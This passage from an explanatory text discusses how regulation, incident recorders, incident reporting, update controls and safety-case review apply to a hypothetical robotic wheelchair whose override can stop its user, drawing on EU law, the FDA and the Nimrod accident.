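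Under the Machinery Regulation, a "withdrawal" keeps a product in the supply chain from reaching customers, while a "recall" gets it back from people who already have it. Recalling the whole wheelchair could leave its user stuck at home, so the makers should be able to disable the override and leave the chair working. Even this can be dangerous if she relies on the chair to find kerbs, so they should tell her beforehand, make the change while the chair is parked, and offer her an attendant for the first few trips.

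### Recorders, incident reports and updates

In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box" that would continuously record a robot's sensor readings and relevant internal data, so investigators could find out what the robot did and why. ETHICBOTS had recommended a black box for learning robots a decade earlier, but Winfield and Jirotka wanted one in every robot and autonomous system. They called it ethical because they thought it would be wrong to release robots whose accidents nobody could investigate.

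The wheelchair's specification requires a recording only around each override, so if the chair failed to notice a drop and its user fell, there would be no record of the fall. The specification should instead require the chair to record continuously, overwrite old data, and keep the previous 30 seconds whenever it stops the user, tilts sharply or hits something. The user should also be able to save a recording by pressing a button, in case the chair does something wrong without detecting it.

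These recordings could reveal where she goes. The specification lets her decide who sees them, but the makers cannot apply their thresholds without data. As a compromise, the chair could send only weekly totals of commands, stops and countermands, while she keeps the detailed recordings. The totals would not show which stops were unnecessary, so attendants and volunteers could judge a sample of them. After a serious accident, an investigator from outside the company should read the recording, with her permission or a court's.

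Under the Medical Device Regulation, manufacturers must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it. The limit is 10 days if the incident involved a death or an unexpected serious deterioration in someone's health, and 2 days if it seriously threatens public health. Manufacturers must also report a significant rise in less serious incidents if it could affect the balance of benefits and risks. A needless stop that injures nobody would hardly ever qualify as serious, so manufacturers should publish the number of such stops voluntarily.

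The AI Act will eventually require makers of some medical robots to report breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The duty could cover an unlawful restraint that caused no injury. But it applies only to high-risk AI, so it would probably not cover the wheelchair.

Under the Machinery Regulation, a software update counts as a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer did not plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it requires certain further protective measures. An update that made the chair stop twice as often would not count if the manufacturer had planned it, even though it would greatly affect the user.

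The makers need a stricter rule. Besides rerunning the situations with agreed answers, they should try each new version on a few chairs before sending it to the rest. If the update changes when the chair stops, they should also repeat the sensitivity and specificity tests and go back to the first stage. If it gives the chair more authority, such as permission to steer or to hold someone for longer, the evaluator should start again by asking whether that authority is justified. Boeing's extension of MCAS to low speeds shows why evidence about a weaker version is not enough to justify a stronger one.

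Under US law, a maker can submit a plan to the FDA describing future software changes and the tests it will run on them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application each time. This works well for improving a sensor, but a plan should not let the maker increase the chair's authority without seeking approval again.

### Can approval become mere paperwork?

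The loss of a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft in 2006 is a strong example for critics of such procedures. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. In his 2009 review, Charles Haddon-Cave called its safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people who prepared the safety case had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. They treated the work as a formality and missed the danger that probably caused the fire.

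An ethics argument could go wrong more easily, because a claim such as "the chair respects autonomy" is harder to disprove than a claim about a fuel pipe. Porter and colleagues discuss similar criticisms by Munn, who argues that ethical principles are too vague, too far removed from engineers' work and too hard to enforce. Human oversight can also become a formality. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes an expert who complains that too many people treat oversight as a panacea and stop worrying once a person is watching.

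Porter and colleagues reply that their pattern is a starting point for deliberation, not a checklist. Because it links each claim to its evidence, a critic can find and challenge a weak step. Porter and colleagues also expect ethical arguments to become harder to ignore as regulators begin to use them. This defence is reasonable, but it describes how people ought to use the pattern, and the Nimrod's safety case was also supposed to make people think. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, but to make them shorter and have the people responsible for the aircraft write them instead of outside contractors.

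The wheelchair's makers could follow that advice, and also pay an outsider to argue against release and include wheelchair users among the reviewers. They should publish the thresholds before the first stage and the results after each one. Publishing these numbers makes it harder for the company to change its standards later without anyone noticing, though it does not fix a bad argument for release.

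An evaluator can also ask what the argument changed. In the invented case, slow responses at night led to the refusal of the resident's hold. If every claim in a real file succeeded at the first attempt and nobody can name a resulting design change, the company probably decided to release the robot before anyone wrote the argument.
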